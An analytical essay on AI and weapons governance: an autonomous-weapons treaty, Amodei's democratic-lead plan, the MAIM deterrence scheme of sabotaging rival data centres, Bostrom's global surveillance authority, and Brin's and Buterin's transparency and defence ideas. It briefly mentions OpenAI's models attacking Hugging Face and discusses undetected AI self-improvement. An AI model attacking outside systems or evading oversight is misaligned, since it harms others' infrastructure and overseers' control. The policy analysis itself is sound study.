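A government that obeyed the treaty could lose to one that cheated, and this fear is reasonable because compliance is hard to verify. The fear is most justified at the front line, where jamming gives armies a powerful reason to let drones choose targets alone. An army that holds back may lose ground and lives if its enemy's drones can hunt infantry without a radio link and its own cannot.

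A side that obeyed the ban could still use autonomous weapons for defence and, away from civilians, to attack vehicles and artillery. Its disadvantage would therefore be smaller than under a ban on all autonomous weapons. Armies also have reason to avoid unpredictable weapons, which may attack their own troops, so a great power should find the ban on those the easier of the two prohibitions to accept.

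A treaty could also reduce the supply of autonomous weapons to groups that would never sign it. The UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons that target people could reach armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit the weapons. These groups would find it harder to buy or steal them if fewer factories made them. A ban would do less to limit drones that a workshop can build from hobby parts and free software.

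States that want a binding treaty do not have to wait for Russia and the United States. Stop Killer Robots (2026) describes a procedure under which a majority of the convention's parties, 65 or more, could call a negotiating conference open to all states. About 100 countries support binding rules, well above that threshold, although some may not be parties. The majority might still be unable to adopt a protocol at the conference, because the parties have adopted earlier protocols by consensus. Supporters could avoid this problem by negotiating outside the convention.

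Governments have negotiated weapons bans outside the convention before. When talks under the convention produced only weak limits on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write their own treaty, and they agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. Norway led a similar effort that in 2008 banned cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Even so, most of the countries that once produced anti-personnel mines have stopped, and members of the mine treaty have destroyed tens of millions of mines.

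These treaties are an imperfect model for autonomous weapons because inspectors can count mines and watch them being destroyed, whereas a state that gives up a software setting can restore it overnight. The mine ban has also weakened as the fear of war has grown. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the treaty. All but Finland had abstained in the General Assembly's 2024 vote on autonomous weapons.

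## The main answers to who should be in control

The five countries that left the mine treaty no longer wanted to give up a weapon that Russia keeps. Anyone who doubts that rivals will obey a common rule has to decide who should hold a dangerous technology. Most writers would give it to the democracies, to rivals who can stop one another, to an international authority, or to as many people as possible. All four choices still allow a ban on some uses for everyone, as many governments want for autonomous weapons.

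### Democracies keep the lead and bind themselves

The first answer is that democracies should be the first to build autonomous weapons and AI that can read and make sense of the world's electronic communications, and should sell China no chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this case in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He argues that autocrats still need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but these systems would remove that limit.

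At home, Amodei would let democracies use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his essay at length in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei calls domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. He finds autonomous weapons a harder case because democracies may need them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he worries most that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

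In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed making these limits law. Under its proposals, courts or a legal review panel might be able to switch off autonomous weapons, and nobody could use them inside the country. Agencies could no longer get around privacy law by buying personal data. Anyone facing legal action by the government would have access to AI as capable as the government's own. A coalition of democracies would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries, and admit only countries that reject AI-powered repression.

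One objection is that this fuels a race. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but asks what a "lead" consists of and how China would react to an overwhelming American one. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, defeats its own purpose. If the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, that is a reason to race, but it also gives the country's rival a strong reason to attack before that happens and gives both a reason to skimp on safety.

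Amodei replies that if democracies don't build the technology, authoritarian governments will. But he has moved somewhat towards his critics' position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that developers must improve their models more slowly. Under his plan, as described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits on how fast they progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He insists that China must not overtake the United States in the meantime.

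The plan depends heavily on the size of the lead, because a developer seven months ahead can spend at most seven months on safety before its rival catches up. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, lag by only four to seven months at hacking. He therefore needs either a larger lead or China's cooperation, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has been encouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

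The other objection is that Amodei's answer relies on governments that may change. The month after his January essay, the Pentagon rejected the two limits that Anthropic had put in its contract. Mowshowitz thinks the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. Racing also makes it harder for a country to set limits on itself. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), companies such as OpenAI have opposed rules on copyrighted material by arguing that they would damage America's chances against China.

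Amodei writes that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and he wants checks on both. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow.

Laws would be a better check than promises, but the coalition has no obvious way to enforce them against its strongest member. It could withhold chips from a small country whose government spied on the opposition, but hardly from the United States, which controls much of the supply. Admitting only democracies isn't enough either, as the spyware scandals in Hungary and Spain showed.

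### Rivals hold each other in check

The second answer is that no country can be trusted with a monopoly. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival become dominant. They want governments to turn this threat of sabotage into a system of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

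A government would start by spying on its rival's AI projects. If it saw a bid for dominance, it could secretly tamper with a model's training, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb them. Rivals would tell each other in advance what would provoke each step. The clearest provocation would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers.

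In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say such sabotage is feasible because the data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and security at most AI companies is lax. They answer several critics, some of whom doubt that a rival would notice a bid in time. Jason Ross Arnold says it is difficult to see what a rival is developing. David Abecassis thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND worry that a government with poor intelligence would attack too early.

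Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years, and that poor visibility would make any race dangerous even without their proposal. The second point is fair, but it doesn't make detection easier. Even OpenAI was slow to notice its own models' attack on Hugging Face. A foreign agency would have to tell from outside a data centre whether people or machines were doing the research.

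Rehman and Abecassis also doubt that the threat would deter a determined state. The state loses its programme whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival notices 80 percent of attempts, acts on 80 percent of those, and succeeds in 80 percent of its attacks. It then stops only about 51 percent of attempts (0.8³). For trying not to be worthwhile, failure would have to harm the state, beyond the loss of its programme, almost as much as success would benefit it. If the rival could stop 90 percent of attempts, additional harm equal to one-ninth of that benefit would be enough.

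Hendrycks and Khoja do describe further consequences for a state that pursues such a project. It must divert money and time from research to protect the project against sabotage, and if it ignores every warning, it reveals its intentions, after which others can consider "sober next steps". If this means war with a nuclear power over a data centre, the threat is hard to believe. They add that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly where that limit lies. But two governments may honestly disagree about whether a recursion has begun, because it is harder to see than a blackout caused by a cyberattack.

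Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But after the United States bombed the sites, Iran kept international inspectors out of them. Sabotage can therefore delay a rival while leaving the attacker knowing less about what the rival does next. MAIM also does nothing to protect people from surveillance by their own government.

### An international authority holds or polices the technology

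Nick Bostrom, whose urn argument appeared earlier, describes two remedies for a world in which technology makes devastation easy. Neither rivals nor democracies can provide them alone. If an individual could destroy a city, states would need "preventive policing" good enough to stop nearly everyone who tried. If the danger came from states, the world would need global governance that could make them cooperate even when their security was at stake. Bostrom thinks the world may need both remedies, but he does not claim that it should build them now, and he does not insist on a world government.

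To show what preventive policing might require, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings, and an officer reviews any that look suspicious and can send help or the police. He chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of what else a government could do with the system.

The authority could become a tyrant. People under an ordinary dictatorship can sometimes flee abroad or get help from another country, but under a worldwide one they could do neither. Machines would also do much of the watching, so fewer people would be in a position to refuse orders, a danger also raised in the argument about AI-enabled coups.

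Bostrom responds by proposing to divide control of the information. Several independent bodies would have to approve before anyone could use the system, and each official would see only what the task required. Suppose three bodies must approve every search, and each would wrongly approve 10 percent of abusive requests. If they judge independently, all three would approve only 0.1 percent of abusive requests. But if each also wrongly refuses 10 percent of proper requests, the system would block about 27 percent of those (1 − 0.9³), which is a serious failure if a blocked search would have stopped a mass killing. The protection also disappears if the same government appoints all three bodies.

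The power the authority needs depends on the technology. The authority proposed in 1946 would have run mines and reactors without watching everyone. An authority that licensed the largest AI data centres could be similarly limited. But it could do little about an open-weight model that people had already copied, and stopping that model's misuse might require something closer to the surveillance necklace Bostrom describes.

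Governments also have to agree to create the authority, and in 1946 the Soviet Union would not accept the inspections it required. Bostrom's argument gives governments a reason to agree but doesn't show how one could safely go first. He points out that surveillance and institutions take a long time to build, so a government that waits for proof of the danger may start too late. But building them early gives the government the means of repression even if the danger never comes.

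### Everyone can watch and defend

The science fiction writer David Brin took the opposite approach in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He expected cameras to become so small and cheap that no law could keep them out of public places. He described two cities with cameras on every lamp post. In one, only the police see the pictures, while in the other, any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin argued that since the cameras are coming anyway, the important question is whether citizens can also watch the people who are watching them.

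The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that equal visibility doesn't make people equally powerful. If you and a police officer learn each other's names, the officer is still the only one who can make an arrest. Seeing an attack also doesn't stop it. In 2020 a teenager filmed the Minneapolis police officer Derek Chauvin kneeling on George Floyd's neck. Her video did not save Floyd, though it helped convict Chauvin of murder.

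Brin replies that officials behave better when they expect citizens to expose them, and that citizens can organise to hold the powerful to account. This works only if a court or an electorate will act on what people see. The Citizen Lab's work on Pegasus supports him up to a point, because private researchers exposed abuses that governments had hidden, and the United States blacklisted NSO. In China, a video of police arresting a protester would probably endanger whoever filmed it and have no consequences for the police.

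Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, adds physical and digital defence to visibility. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed "d/acc", where the d stands mainly for "defensive" and "decentralised". It means speeding up technologies that protect their users without giving anyone power over others. Clean indoor air slows the spread of a germ no matter who released it, and well-designed software keeps out both criminals and secret police. This partly answers the complaint that seeing a threat doesn't stop it, because such defences work even if nobody identifies the attacker.

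The defences may come too late, or may help attackers more than defenders. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite attackers' advantages as a reason to keep the most dangerous AI abilities from spreading. Amodei thinks attackers have a strong advantage in biology. Even cheap precautions against biological attacks are often missing. Mowshowitz cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu. Many defensive tools, such as AI models that find software flaws, can also be used to attack.

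In a January 2025 follow-up, Buterin suggested that if other measures proved too weak, governments might buy time by cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. One way would be to build industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies all sign an approval every week. The same signatures would keep every chip running, so the bodies would hold a large power but couldn't use it to favour one user or shut off another. Governments would need to have the mechanism built into the chips before the emergency.

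### What evidence should change their minds

Brin's and Buterin's answers work only if defence keeps up with attack, while the other answers are mostly plans for what to do if it doesn't. Open-weight models will soon provide a test. Once one matches Claude Mythos Preview across most hacking tasks, anyone with enough hardware can use it to attack hospitals and water companies that have had limited time to prepare. If serious losses then rise sharply despite well-funded repairs, Buterin should accept longer restrictions on dangerous models. If losses stay about the same for two years, Amodei and Hendrycks should accept earlier releases, and supporters of Bostrom's policing should worry less about what individuals can do with software. That result would be weak evidence about biological attacks, where attackers may keep their advantage.

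Amodei and supporters of an international authority also rely on keeping others from getting the technology for a long time. With both the atomic bomb and armed drones, that failed within a decade. Amodei writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, but the gaps measured so far have been only months. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* attributes the democracies' lead to computing power. If the United States tightens its chip controls and the gap still stays at a few months, Amodei should stop relying on the lead, and supporters of an authority should doubt that controlling chips is enough to keep others out.

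A gap that grew to several years would count against Buterin's view, because it would show that governments can keep a technology from most people long enough for selected defenders to prepare. It would also rebut Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM who doubt that one state can pull far ahead. But if the rival that fell behind did nothing, its inaction would show that states are less willing to sabotage each other than Hendrycks expects.

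They also disagree about whom to trust. Amodei's answer works only if democracies pass limits that their own leaders dislike, and then obey them. If the United States has the best AI surveillance for several years and Congress still hasn't restricted the purchase of personal data, he should doubt that the lead makes Americans freer. Supporters of an international authority should look at the record of existing inspectors. The United States spied through the UN inspections in Iraq, which suggests that a strong member could also use a larger authority for its own purposes. An inspectorate that repeatedly ruled against its strongest members and survived would be good evidence to the contrary. Hendrycks trusts each rival to judge when sabotage is justified, so an attack on a harmless project after a false alarm should make him reconsider.

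A randomised trial by David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock provides some evidence on Brin's answer. It covered more than 2,000 police officers in Washington, D.C., and found that body cameras had no detectable effect on the use of force. This counts against the idea that being watched is enough to improve behaviour. But the police kept the recordings, so the trial is closer to Brin's first city than his second. His view would be much harder to defend if police forces did no better when citizens could freely see their recordings.

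The danger of the transition depends heavily on how fast AI can improve itself once it does the research without people. If self-improvement produces a decisive advantage within weeks, as Abecassis fears, a rival would have little time to notice and respond. Hendrycks would then have to move his limit to a much earlier stage of research. Amodei should worry more that a small American lead would tempt China to attack, and an international authority would need its powers before self-improvement began. If the process takes years, governments would have time to build defences and negotiate, and both racing and sabotage would be harder to justify. The companies doing the research will probably learn how fast self-improvement is before any government does, which is a good reason to put outside evaluators in their laboratories now.
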